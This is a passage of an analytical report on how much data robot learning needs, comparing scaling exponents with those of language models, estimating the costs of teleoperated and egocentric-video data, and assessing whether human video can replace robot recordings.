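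Each of these steep curves is based on six points, too few to estimate whether the score would level off below 1. The researchers project that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take data from 1,191 places. At 50 demonstrations per place, that is nearly 60,000 demonstrations of one simple action. Each policy also learned only one task, and started from an image model already trained on ordinary pictures. A pouring policy without that earlier training scored 0.03 instead of 0.90, so part of the efficiency came from data outside robotics.

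Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) are more pessimistic about variety. In *Teach and Grow*, they argue that the necessary combinations of physical conditions grow too fast for anyone to record, because the conditions "multiply rather than add". Ten object positions, ten camera angles and ten materials would give a thousand combinations. A robot that has learned to cope with clutter and with new materials separately may still fail when it meets both. This argument supports their own method, which they propose as an alternative to retraining.

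The results for pouring and mouse placement suggest that robots don't always need to see every combination, because policies can learn some factors separately and combine them, at least for simple tasks with the same arm and camera. The policies trained on only 32 of the 1,024 possible pairings of 32 places and 32 objects, but scored 0.88 and 0.92 with new objects in new places. Nie and colleagues may still be right about harder cases, such as those where a material's stiffness changes which grip will work.

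Generalist AI also concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published evidence is less clear. It compared models pretrained on eight datasets, ranging from recordings of prescribed tasks to recordings in which people did whatever they liked. On tasks requiring dexterity, the best and worst prediction errors differed by less than 5 percent. Merging two of the datasets produced a higher error than using either alone, but the merged set did best on some tasks by a second measure, of how close a model's predicted actions stay to plausible ones. Generalist AI doesn't say how large each dataset was, so readers can't separate the effect of variety from that of volume.

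### Repeated and nearly repeated recordings

Language-model developers have a similar problem when they run out of new text and train on the same documents again. A second reading helps, but less than new text would. Astribot's *Mind to Hand* (2025), from a Chinese robot maker, applies a formula for this effect to robot recordings. Muennighoff and colleagues had developed it for language models in 2023. It replaces the amount of data D in the scaling law with an effective amount D′:

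D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of times the model repeats it after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* were 10, ten repetitions would be worth as much as 6.3 new datasets of the same size, and no number of repetitions would be worth more than 10 such datasets.

The Astribot team trained a model repeatedly on recordings of a robot picking up and placing objects. The formula closely predicted the error on recordings held back from training. The team doesn't report the value of R*, so the result supports the shape of the curve but doesn't show how many repetitions are worthwhile. Xiaomi's test also showed the limits of repetition. With 2,500 or 5,000 hours of data, the prediction error on new recordings fell and then rose as training continued, a sign that the model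 was memorising its data. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the error kept falling.

Strictly, the formula covers exact repetition, but many robot recordings are near-repetitions. If a worker stocks the same shelf all day, the hundredth recording differs from the first by a few centimetres here and there, so its value must lie between that of a repeated recording and a new one. Teleoperated recordings tend to come from a narrow range of tasks and places, which *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* gives as a reason for using handheld grippers.

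The Astribot team removed near-duplicate recordings before training. For recordings of the same step in a task, its software projected each arm's path onto three flat grids and marked the squares the path crossed. If two paths covered almost the same squares, it kept only one. The team also artificially varied the lighting and viewpoint of its training images. A model trained without these variations did poorly on altered images, while a model trained with them made smaller errors, even on recordings with new objects and backgrounds. Some of the useful variety may therefore be easy to produce, though a robot can't learn how an unfamiliar object moves from changes in an image's lighting.

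More computing power can't make up for limited data indefinitely. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a fixed 6,692 hours of robot actions from public datasets. RoboJEPA is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a given movement. To act, the robot tests many sequences of movements in the model and chooses the one that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal.

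The researchers' scaling law therefore describes compute, not data:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the number of operations used in training, and γ lets the exponent change as C grows. The researchers fitted the law to models of up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. On recordings from a real robot, the predictions were off by 0.0006, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law.

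The more accurate law also predicts less room for improvement. In simulated scenes, the ordinary power law predicted that further training could eventually reduce the error to 0.075, while the more accurate law put the limit at about 0.17. The researchers concluded that their models were close to the limit of what they could learn from these data, and that further progress would probably require more recordings and more diverse ones.

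### Comparing robots with language models

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, tried to find a typical exponent for the whole field. They examined 327 papers and fitted a separate curve to each experiment that reported success rates for at least three amounts of data. The average α across 131 such curves was 0.276, with averages of 0.389 for tasks classed as familiar to the model and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones. At these values, halving the part of the failure rate that more data can remove would take about 6 times as much data for familiar tasks and 88 times as much for unfamiliar ones.

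Sartor and Thompson concluded that robots improve "notably faster" with scale than language models do. For language, they used Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws, whose exponents for data and model size are 0.095 and 0.076. (Sartor and Thompson's table appears to swap the two.) With an exponent of 0.095, halving the error takes about 1,500 times as much text, far more than any of their averages for robots.

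Comparing Sartor and Thompson's robot exponents with the 2020 language exponents is misleading, because the robot curves include a constant E for the error that more data can't remove, and the 2020 language curves don't. Suppose a model's error falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and then to 2.25 as its data grow tenfold each time. If more data can't remove 2.0 of that error, the removable part halves at each step and the exponent α is 0.30. If we assume that all of the error is removable, the same numbers give an α of about 0.06. Hoffmann and colleagues included such a constant when they fitted scaling laws for language models in 2022, and their exponent for data was about 0.28, almost the same as Sartor and Thompson's average for robots.

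The choice of error measure has a similar effect. Lin and colleagues also measured their policies' average squared prediction error, which gave an α of 0.32 for both tasks, about half the value from the testers' scores.

| What researchers increased | What they counted as error | α | Increase needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places and objects, for one task | Gap between the tester's score and a perfect score | 0.58 to 0.68 | About 3 times |
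| Places and objects, for one task | Squared difference from recorded movements | 0.32 | 9 times |
| Hours of handheld-gripper recordings | Failure rate on four tasks in new surroundings | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Demonstrations, familiar tasks, many papers | Failure rate above a fitted minimum | 0.39 | 6 times |
| Demonstrations, unfamiliar tasks, many papers | Failure rate above a fitted minimum | 0.155 | 88 times |
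| Text, 2020 | Error in predicting the next token | 0.095 | 1,500 times |
| Text, 2022 | The same error above a fitted minimum | 0.28 | 12 times |

These results don't indicate whether robots generally learn faster or more slowly from extra data than language models do, because failed attempts at a task, such as storing a shoe, and errors in predicting words aren't measured in the same unit.

The averages across papers are also less reliable than they look. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three points, so a close fit to three points proves little. In the typical experiment, the largest dataset was only ten times the size of the smallest. Most of the curves came from simulations or standard benchmarks, and only 24 came from real robots. Many of the curves came from the same papers, so they are not independent. Sartor and Thompson also restricted their analysis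 to exponents between 0 and 1, which excludes experiments where more data made the robot worse.

The figure for unfamiliar tasks is particularly uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.094 to 0.216, so halving the removable failures could take 25 to 1,600 times the data. Excluding poorly fitting curves raised the average from 0.155 to 0.215, which lowers the requirement from 88 times the data to 25 times. The uncertainty is unfortunate because a general-purpose robot will constantly meet unfamiliar tasks.

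### From lower error to a capable robot

A policy with a lower prediction error doesn't always perform better on a robot. When Lin and colleagues compared two ways of adapting the image model in their pouring policy, the version with the lower prediction error scored 0.72 on the robot, and the other scored 0.90. In the experiment that varied only the objects, increasing their number to 16 raised the prediction error even though the robot performed better. Lin and colleagues ended up using prediction error mainly to catch policies with obvious faults.

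RoboJEPA found that performance improved much more consistently with compute when models were trained to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. With two-step training, a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion on a task that required reaching around an obstacle. Prediction error seems to be a useful guide to performance when the predictions resemble what the robot must do, which is hard to ensure for a robot with thousands of possible jobs.

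Prediction can also improve steadily while a robot's abilities change suddenly. In simulation, none of the RoboJEPA models could push an object to a target until training reached about 10^22 operations, although moving the arm to a given position had worked at a hundredth of that. The jump can be even larger with human video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that DYNA-2 never turned a key in a lockbox when trained on up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90 percent of the time with a million hours.

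The rate at which robots complete long tasks may stay near zero and then rise quickly as they get more data, because a task often fails if any one of its steps fails. A robot that performs each of 20 steps correctly 80 percent of the time will complete the whole sequence in about 1 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, it will succeed in 36 percent of attempts. A flat success curve for a hard task is therefore weak evidence that more data won't help. Developers also can't use a smooth curve for prediction error to tell when the robot will start to complete the task.

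Even a perfect curve wouldn't show how much data a general-purpose robot needs, because nobody knows what level of error to aim for. Language-model developers didn't know in advance what level would produce a useful assistant either. Generalist AI can estimate its model's prediction error on clothes handling after a billion recorded movements, but not whether a robot with that error could do the laundry in an unfamiliar house. Success rates are easier to interpret, but they also apply only to the tasks researchers chose to test.

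The most useful missing measurement is how performance on entirely new tasks improves as a robot learns more tasks. Lin and colleagues did not measure this because they expected it to require data from thousands of tasks. Xiaomi's scaling test used new surroundings and objects, but all four tasks had appeared in post-training. If skills carry over well between tasks, each additional task should need less data than the last, and the total amount of data could stay manageable even with an exponent of 0.3. Otherwise, a developer may have to repeat much of the data collection for every new kind of work.

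## What robot data cost and how fast they are being collected

Premise 3 is that people must collect robot data on purpose, and that the cost limits how much they can collect. The scaling results suggest that a dependable robot could need millions of hours of recordings, so the price per hour matters. Most published prices come from China, where data collection has become an industry. The dollar figures below assume seven yuan to the dollar.

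### What a recorded hour requires

Teleoperation requires both a robot and a person to steer it, and Potter considers this expense the method's biggest drawback. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes their movements clumsy. As he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

Eight hours of work may yield even less than the eight hours of data Goldberg complained about. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, published in the newsletter insidecm, estimated the yield from published figures about AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker with a large data factory in Shanghai. Every robot there has its own operator, and some tasks need a second person to put the objects back after each attempt. At a mock drinks shop, operators completed about 200 recordings a day, which averaged 10.7 seconds each in AgiBot's public dataset.

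200 recordings × 10.7 seconds ≈ 36 minutes a day

One usable hour therefore takes about 1.7 days of a robot's and an operator's time. At wages of 21 to 26 yuan an hour, the operator costs 265 to 416 yuan. insidecm priced the robot at 308,100 yuan, the average for a humanoid from another maker, Leju. Spread over three years, that is 281 yuan a day, or 473 yuan per usable hour. The total is roughly 740 to 890 yuan before labelling, rent and quality control.

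The factory as a whole seems much less productive than that station. It collected just over a million recordings in about its first nine months. With 100 robots, that is less than seven minutes per robot per day. Robots stand idle while staff repair them or rebuild the scenes. At that rate, a usable hour costs about 4,000 to 4,800 yuan. This higher estimate is uncertain, because AgiBot may have collected more than it disclosed and may have had fewer than 100 robots at the start. AgiBot also builds its own robots, presumably for less than Leju charges.

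Buyers pay less than some of these estimates. 易 (2026) found in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an investigation for Huxiu, that an hour of teleoperated data sells for about 500 to 1,000 yuan. Chen reports in *Hype or real cash flow* that AgiBot's prices can reach several hundred yuan. If insidecm is right, some data factories lose money on every hour they sell.

Sun Xiao, who runs a data-collection business in Hangzhou, gave a more favorable account. He told 雨谷 (2026), in *B面具身智能*, that his gross margin is about 30 percent and that he has more orders than he can fill. But he had been in the business for less than two months, and the equipment he showed the reporter was a handheld gripper, so we may learn little about teleoperation from his margin.

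The only price available in dollars comes from a supplier's own guide, Robotics Center's *What to Look For in a Robot Data Provider*, which gives a typical range of $150 to $500 for an hour of the operator's time. That hour may produce much less than an hour of usable data.

Handheld grippers and head-mounted cameras can collect data without the cost of a robot. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports that companies offer gripper users about 20 yuan an hour. Scroll describes Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in her fifties, who earns the same rate for filming her chores six hours a day. A garment worker in 易's investigation gets only 10 yuan an hour on top of her wages, because she wears the camera while doing her normal job. As with Tesla's cars, the data come from recording what people were doing anyway, so premise 3 is only partly true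 of this kind of data.

Collectors are paid only for footage that passes review. 易 tried a platform run by Maniformer, an AgiBot subsidiary, and recorded about 30 minutes of wiping tables and similar chores. Reviewers accepted a little over 20 minutes, which earned less than 10 yuan. Renting the camera cost 19 yuan a day at a promotional rate, so someone who recorded one acceptable hour a day at the base rate of 20 yuan would have 1 yuan left after paying the rental. The platform advertised 45 yuan an hour, but only collectors who reach the highest daily bonus get that much. Customers can reject footage that the platform has already accepted and paid to process.

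Preparing footage for training can cost more than recording it. An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and another 500 to 700 to prepare, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*. Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley supplier of egocentric video, tracks the wearer's hands, aiming for millimetre accuracy, then describes the actions in words and indexes the video by content, its founder said in 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*. People then check the results. Some footage was wasted because the wearer's hands kept leaving the view of the small cameras Maxinsights first used, so the company built a headset with a 270-degree view.

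The expert's figures add up to 600 to 800 yuan an hour, but 易 found that data recorded without a robot sell for only 100 to 300. The two figures probably describe different products. Some customers buy plain footage for pretraining, while others want exact hand movements converted for a particular robot. EconoTimes adds that buyers may specify the lighting, background and movements, and may demand exclusive rights. Exclusive rights prevent the seller from spreading the cost over several customers, and a competitor that wants similar data has to pay to have them collected again.

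### What 100,000 years would cost

Goldberg's 100,000 years is about 877 million hours. Multiplying that by each hourly price gives the cost of collecting that much robot data. The table also includes 10 million hours, a target some in the industry mention.

| Kind of data | Yuan per hour | 10 million hours | 877 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage, capture only | 100 | $140 million | $12.5 billion |
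| Gripper recordings or egocentric video, selling price | 100 to 300 | $140 million to $430 million | $12.5 billion to $38 billion |
| Footage, capture and preparation | 600 to 800 | $860 million to $1.1 billion | $75 billion to $100 billion |
| Teleoperation, selling price | 500 to 1,000 | $710 million to $1.4 billion | $63 billion to $125 billion |
| Teleoperation, insidecm's higher cost estimate | 4,000 to 4,800 | $5.7 billion to $6.9 billion | $500 billion to $600 billion |

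Venture capitalists had invested nearly $12 billion in humanoid robot start-ups in 2026 by the end of November, more than twice the previous full-year record, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom that Lichtenberg cites. That would almost cover the cost of capturing 100,000 years of footage, but not of preparing it or a robotics company's other expenses. At the selling price of teleoperated data, the same money would buy only 10 to 19 percent of the hours in 100,000 years.

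Language models attract much more money than robotics. In the 2025 interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Patel put the combined revenue of language-model companies at $20 billion to $30 billion a year. They also spend investors' money, so their budgets exceed their revenue. If robotics attracted similar sums, its companies could buy 100,000 years of plain footage within a year or two. The same amount of teleoperated data would take at least two years of that revenue, and perhaps six.

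These totals are based on the assumption that an hour of video is as useful as an hour of teleoperation, which is probably wrong. At the selling prices above, an hour of video costs between a tenth and three fifths as much as an hour of teleoperation, depending on which ends of the price ranges apply. Video is the better buy if an hour of it is worth more than that fraction of an hour of teleoperation. The totals are also based on prices staying the same during an enormous expansion. Automation could lower prices, but finding new homes, workplaces and tasks could raise them.

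Cost is much less of an obstacle for smaller targets. In a rough projection from Xiaomi's scaling test, reaching a 5 percent failure rate on four tasks would take about 4 million hours of gripper recordings and egocentric video. At 100 to 300 yuan an hour, that data would cost about $57 million to $171 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on premise 1. Anyone who thinks 10 million hours would be enough can't easily argue that money will prevent their collection, at least if the cheap kinds of data are good enough.

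The methods differ even more in their physical requirements than in price. If each robot recorded 36 minutes a day for 300 days a year, collecting 877 million hours by teleoperation in one year would take almost 5 million robots, each with its own operator. China shipped 23,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard. Filming the same number of hours would take about half a million people wearing cameras for six hours a day, or 1 million to 1.5 million if only a third to a half of the footage were usable. The Chinese retailer JD.com already plans to recruit up to 600,000 people to record video.

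Money may not have been the main constraint at Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, even in 2025. Patel asked its co-founder Sergey Levine why it didn't hire 100 times as many robot operators. Levine replied that more of the same data could teach robots more tasks, but that useful robots must also work quickly, reliably and sensibly in unusual situations. He said the company was still working out which data would teach them to do that.

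### How fast collection is growing

The largest robot research datasets of around 2023 held a few tens of hours, Karl Pertsch told Davison in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Pertsch helped organise Open X-Embodiment, a shared dataset that pooled data from 21 institutions and reached about 2,000 hours within months. Most of those recordings came from laboratories, so for a related dataset, DROID, 50 collectors on three continents took robots into more realistic places, including students' homes. One of Pertsch's colleagues spent much of the project driving robots around in rented vans. New places improve a policy more than repeated demonstrations do, so the cost of good teleoperated data includes moving the robots.

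Physical Intelligence then collected roughly 10,000 hours for π0. By November 2025, Generalist AI was adding more than that every week. Maxinsights has grown even faster, from a first order for 200 hours of egocentric video in 2025 to nearly 2 million hours by November 2026. By then it could collect up to 450,000 hours, or about 51 years, of video a month. Goldberg had assumed in his forecast that one year of robot data would be collected per year.

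Maxinsights' figures come from its founder, but they are consistent with one another. The company has about 4,000 collectors, so each would have to deliver about 112 hours of video in a peak month, which a person could do by working four or five hours a day. The founder forecasts $250 million in revenue for 2026. If the company produced at its peak rate all year, that would be about $46 (320 yuan) per hour of video, slightly above the top of easy's price range. Lower output would imply a higher price per hour, unless the company sold some video more than once.

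Chinese collectors report similar growth. Maniformer has collected over a million hours of data without using robots, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*. Noematrix has more than 100,000 hours from homes in 47 cities, according to Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026). JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours of video in two years, an average of about 96,000 hours a week.

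Centres that use robots are far behind. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center has more than 150 robots and over 100 devices that record data without a robot. Yicai Global reports that it has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside customers. The center aims to build a dataset of a million hours.

The Chinese state is helping to pay for such centres. Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?* counted more than 1 billion yuan of local-government orders for data-collection robots in 2025. At Leju's price, that would buy about 3,200 robots. They would produce about 480,000 hours of data a year if they all worked for 250 days at the rate of AgiBot's drinks shop, but only about 130,000 at the rate insidecm calculated for the whole factory. Even the higher figure is only slightly more than the hours of video Maxinsights can collect in a month.

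The totals are hard to compare because collectors count different things. In October 2026, the humanoid maker Figure announced that people had uploaded 37.5 million videos to its recording app. That would be about 104,000 hours if each video lasted ten seconds, or 625,000 if each lasted a minute. Estimates of the world's total supply are just as uncertain. Gasgoo reports an estimate by the Chinese company BrainCo that the world had 500,000 hours of high-quality data in early 2026 and needed 10 million. Gasgoo's report calls this "a gap exceeding 99%", but the gap between those figures is 95 percent. Generalist AI alone had reported 270,000 hours a few months earlier, so the estimate depends heavily on what BrainCo counts as high quality. 雨谷 describes the same 500,000 hours as China's supply alone.

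At Maxinsights' peak rate, one company would need about 160 years to collect 877 million hours, and a hundred such companies would need less than two. The brokerage Zheshang Securities, which 易 cites, expects the market for egocentric video to reach 102.8 billion yuan in 2030. At 100 yuan an hour, that sum would buy more than a billion hours in one year. The forecast assumes that demand will grow enormously and prices will fall, so it is weak evidence that anyone will collect that much. But it does show that a market of 877 million hours is within the range investors now consider.

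### Robots that pay for their own data

A data flywheel would make deliberate collection less important. A company deploys a robot that does useful work, then trains a better model on recordings of that work. The better robot can do more work, which produces more data. Pertsch told Davison that the cost of data would fall rapidly once robots reach this stage, because the value of their work would subsidise data collection.

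A simple calculation shows how large the subsidy could be. Suppose a humanoid at Leju's price does a job for eight hours a day as well as a person who earns 26 yuan an hour. The robot costs 281 yuan a day and its work is worth 208 yuan, so eight hours of recordings cost the remaining 73 yuan, or about 9 yuan an hour. If the robot worked 16 hours a day, its work would be worth more than it costs. With a full-time supervisor on the same wage, the eight-hour robot would produce data for about 35 yuan an hour. These estimates leave out electricity, repairs and processing, and there may not yet be a humanoid that works that well. Still, even if the estimates are wrong by a fairly large amount, the data would cost less than 740 yuan an hour.

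Levine builds his argument on this possibility. He told Patel that robotics probably needs as much experience as language does, but that nobody knows. He finds it more useful to ask how much data a company needs before it can start a "self-sustaining and ever-growing data-collection recipe". If the work pays for the recordings, a company only has to raise enough money in advance to make a robot that customers will use, rather than enough for all 877 million hours. A robot with a narrow job can reach that point sooner, and Levine hoped in 2025 that one would be doing useful work within a year or two.

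He also thinks that household and factory robots can start more easily than self-driving cars. A robot that folds a shirt badly can usually see the mistake and try again, whereas a car's mistake may kill someone. A person working alongside the robot can also help. While developing π0.5, Levine's team found that once the model was good enough, people could produce useful training data by telling it in words which object to pick up next, as well as by steering its every movement.

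Levine has an interest in this argument, since his company pitches general-purpose robots to investors. The amount of data needed to start is also unknown and could be large. Robotera, a Chinese robot maker, wants its robots to reach about 70 points out of 100 before they work at customers' sites, its co-founder told Yicai Global. A company whose robots fall short of its threshold still has to pay for all its data.

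In January 2026, Tesla had more than 1,000 Optimus robots in its factories, but The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled* reports that all of them were collecting training data and none was doing useful work. A fleet of this size would matter a lot if the robots could do enough useful work to cover their costs, because about 940 robots working 16 hours a day would record as many hours as Maxinsights collects in its best months.

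Ambi Robotics, Goldberg's company, shows that a data flywheel can work with a robot built for a narrower job. Its package sorters recorded their 22 years of data, or about 193,000 hours, over four years of paid work, after conventional engineering had made them useful enough to sell. Paying people to record data has so far been faster than relying on Ambi's working robots. Generalist AI had collected more hours by November 2025, and Maxinsights could record as many as Ambi did in about two weeks.

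Lack of variety is a more serious problem for the flywheel than slow collection. Companies deploy robots where the work is predictable, so most of the recordings will show the same few tasks, as Ambi's do. Andrei Danescu, the chief executive of Dexory, argued to Lichtenberg that useful data are repetitive, because only continuous recording shows how an operation changes over time. That may be true of tracking warehouse stock, as Dexory's robots do, but it doesn't follow that repetition teaches a robot new physical skills.

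Levine expects robots to take on a wider range of tasks as they improve. A robot might start by making coffee and later run the coffee shop, just as programming assistants went from completing lines to writing larger programs. Repetitive work also produces rare accidents. When one of his company's robots picked up two shirts instead of one, it put the extra shirt back in the bin, which the team hadn't expected. If such moments hold most of the new information, a company could discard nearly all of a working robot's recordings and still learn from the rest. Its total recorded hours would then greatly overstate its progress.

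Patel was also doubtful because language models already have many users and haven't learned every job from them. Levine answered that developers do study how people use the models and improve them accordingly, though the process isn't automatic yet. Robotera offers a little evidence from physical work. Its co-founder said its parcel-handling robots were inaccurate on their first day and took several months to improve, but later robots in similar places might need only a few weeks. He gave no success rates. A similar speedup on an unrelated job would be much better evidence that the flywheel can lead to a general-purpose robot.

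## Whether video of people can replace robot data

Premise 4 is that human video, simulation and language models cannot replace most robot data. Human video has become the main challenge to this premise because people can record it cheaply and without a robot. Several teams have now trained robots on thousands of hours of human video, and one has used a million hours, but every large project still used some robot data. Nearly all the results below come from teams testing their own models.

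### What a video leaves out

Unlike a teleoperated recording, a video of a person contains no robot commands, and much of what matters in handling an object isn't visible. A video of someone unscrewing a jar shows the hand turning, but not how hard the fingers squeeze or how much the lid resists. The hand also often hides the point of contact. Many robots have a two-jaw gripper instead of a human-like hand, so even a perfect record of five human fingers wouldn't show how the gripper should move.

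Robot recordings have some of the same gaps. The recordings used to train Hugging Face's shirt-folding robots contained images and joint positions but no touch data. However, the commands sent to a robot carry some information about force. If an operator tells a gripper to close to two centimetres around a three-centimetre block, it squeezes the block because it can't reach the commanded width. A video of a hand holding the same block shows only that the fingers are three centimetres apart.

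### How developers supply the missing actions

The most direct remedy is to reconstruct the person's movement and treat it as a robot's command. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a project led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, started by estimating the camera's position in every frame, since the wearer's head moves. Another program located 21 points on each hand, including the wrist, relative to the camera. Combining the two gives the wrist's position and orientation in the room:

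W_t = T_t × H_t

Here T_t is the position and orientation of the camera at time t, and H_t is that of the wrist as seen from the camera. The training label is the wrist's movement since the start of a short segment:

ΔW_t = W_0⁻¹ × W_t

If someone holds a cup still and looks around, the label correctly shows no movement. Finally, an optimisation program finds the joint angles that bring a robot hand with 22 moving joints closest to the person's finger positions, without bending any joint too far.

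A two-jaw gripper needs much less detail. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each hand by its position, its orientation and a single number for the grip. It calculates that number from the distance between thumb and index finger and ignores the other three fingers. In one of the paper's models, 12 centimetres counts as fully open, so fingertips 6 centimetres apart become a half-open gripper.

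These choices greatly affect the results. When Zheng and colleagues kept only the wrist movements, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Labels based on fingertip positions worked better on some tasks, but small errors in them often produced implausible hand shapes. *Open-HumanWAM* found that even coordinate systems matter, because datasets differ in details such as which way a wrist's axes point. Converting 1,000 hours of video from four sources to one convention raised success against unfamiliar backgrounds from 43 to 52 percent in simulation. The paper's scaling trend suggests that a similar gain would otherwise have required nearly four times as much video.

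Tracking fails when hands leave the picture, so some developers instead infer a latent (hidden) action from the change between frames. An encoder compresses the difference between two frames into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the second frame from the first frame and the code. Because the code is too short to store a whole picture, it has to record what changed, such as a hand moving left and closing. Developers train a robot model on these codes in place of commands, then use a small set of robot recordings to connect it to real commands. But the code may also record other changes in the picture, such as a moving shadow or a turn of the head.

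*DreamDojo* (2026) used latent actions to train a world model on 44,000 hours of egocentric video. In notes on the paper, davidlxu (2026) reproduces a test of how closely predicted frames matched real ones. On laboratory recordings, the score was 20.58 without pretraining on human video, 20.80 with unlabelled video, 20.91 with latent actions and 20.96 with true action labels. Latent actions gave 88 percent of the benefit of true labels. On a second set of recordings they gave 75 percent, and unlabelled video gave none. But even true labels reduced squared error by only about 8 percent on the laboratory recordings, and a model that predicts better images doesn't necessarily control a robot better.

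A third approach is the world-action model, a robot policy trained to predict future video along with the actions. The video needs no labels, because the next frames are already in the recording. A model that can predict how a towel will crumple has learned something that holds whether a hand or a gripper is pulling it. Designs differ in how they link the two predictions. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, which generates video and actions together, and LingBot-VA, which generates the video first and then works out actions that fit it. DYNA-2, the million-hour model from the American company Dyna Robotics, predicts video only during training, so the robot doesn't have to wait for video to be generated.

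Models that learn by predicting video still benefit from action labels. *Open-HumanWAM* pretrained models on 1,000 hours of human video, with and without hand-movement labels, then trained them all on the same robot demonstrations. The model pretrained without labels succeeded in 13 percent of trials against unfamiliar backgrounds. Labelling half the footage raised this to 35 percent.

Unlabelled video seems more useful alongside plenty of labelled video. gmagazine, a website that reproduces figures from Dyna's technical report, describes a test that added 50,000 unlabelled hours to 50,000 labelled ones. This cut the error in predicting the movements of robots the model hadn't been trained on from 0.340 to 0.120. The extra video didn't improve predictions of human movements, so it probably helped the model apply what it had learned to a different body. In a larger test, adding 750,000 unlabelled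 hours to 250,000 labelled ones reduced the error only from 0.10 to 0.084.

### EgoScale

Zheng and colleagues pretrained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of egocentric video from nearly 10,000 places. To test the effect of scale, they trained five versions on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video, then post-trained each on robot demonstrations. The five test tasks required dexterity, such as separating one card from a deck or drawing liquid into a syringe. Most tasks had 100 teleoperated demonstrations. Average task completion, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

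The error in predicting people's hand movements fell by the same amount with each doubling of the data:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The formula works if D is in thousands of hours, but the paper defines it as the number of hours. With D in hours, the error at 20,000 hours would be negative, which is impossible for a squared error. With D in thousands, the error is 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. Zheng and colleagues see no evidence of diminishing returns, which is true per doubling, but each extra hour helps less. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours reduced the error only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The line would reach zero at around 3 million hours, so it must flatten before then.

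Lower prediction error correlated with better robot performance across the five versions, which is encouraging. But both improved steadily as the hours of video increased, so they would have correlated even if prediction error were a poor guide to robot performance in other circumstances. *Motus2* (2026) found the same straight-line trend between 2,000 and 20,000 hours of stereo video, again for predictions of human movement.

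EgoScale's best results also depended on a small set of matched recordings. People and a robot performed the same 344 tabletop tasks with the same camera arrangement and hand-tracking equipment, which produced about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. After training on these, the model could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It scored 0.88 out of 1 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottles, while versions that lacked either the large video dataset or the matched recordings failed. Folding a shirt wasn't entirely new, since the matched recordings included folding a towel, according to NVIDIA's project page. The paper describes human video as amplifying robot data "rather than replacing" it.

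### DYNA-2 and a very small exponent

Dyna trained versions of its model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of human video. Each dataset contained all the smaller ones and drew on the same sources in the same proportions, so the versions differed mainly in the amount of data. Dyna then post-trained each version on 14 tasks, using at most 10 hours of robot recordings per task. The average scores, from the smallest dataset to the largest, were 20, 28, 45 and 53 percent. Dyna Robotics (2026) mentions "over 15 benchmark tasks" in its press release, but gmagazine and *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* give 14 as the number in the technical report.

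Individual tasks improved unevenly, although the press release also describes the improvement as smooth and free of plateaus. Success at turning the lockbox key jumped from 0 to 90 percent at the last step. The scores for untwisting a bottle cap were 10, 10, 40 and 50 percent. Success at fetching a drink stayed at 83 percent after 100,000 hours. Only 9 of the 14 tasks had their best result at a million hours.

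The last rise in the average, from 45 to 53 percent, also came mostly from the lockbox task, which a tenfold increase in video made possible. If all 14 tasks count equally, the rise is 112 percentage points summed across tasks, and the lockbox contributed 90 of them. The other 13 tasks gained less than 2 points each on average.

Dyna's prediction errors look much less impressive than its task scores. On human recordings kept out of training, the error followed a power law with an exponent of 0.0184. A thousandfold increase in data multiplies the error by

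1,000^(−0.0184) ≈ 0.88

which is a reduction of 12 percent. Over the same range the average task score more than doubled. At this exponent, halving the error would take about 20 million billion times as much data, so anyone who judged the model by this measure alone would conclude that more video was nearly useless.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that much of the error can't be removed. A person facing two cups may pick up either one, and no amount of data will let the model predict which. If 0.050 of the error is unpredictable in this way, the measured fall from 0.062 to 0.054 is two thirds of the error that could be removed. The average also hides gains in precision. The share of predictions that fell within a tight margin of the true movement rose by 51 percent, and a small gain in accuracy can determine whether a key enters a lock.

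Predictions for robots improved faster. Dyna tested the models on recordings of 39 robot tasks before any training on robot data. The error fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.0713, so a thousandfold increase in training data removes 39 percent of it. Most of the improvement and the largest rise in task scores came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. This error is probably the better guide to what a robot can do, but it didn't predict the lockbox result either. It fell only from 0.124 to 0.117 as the robot went from never turning the key to nearly always turning it.

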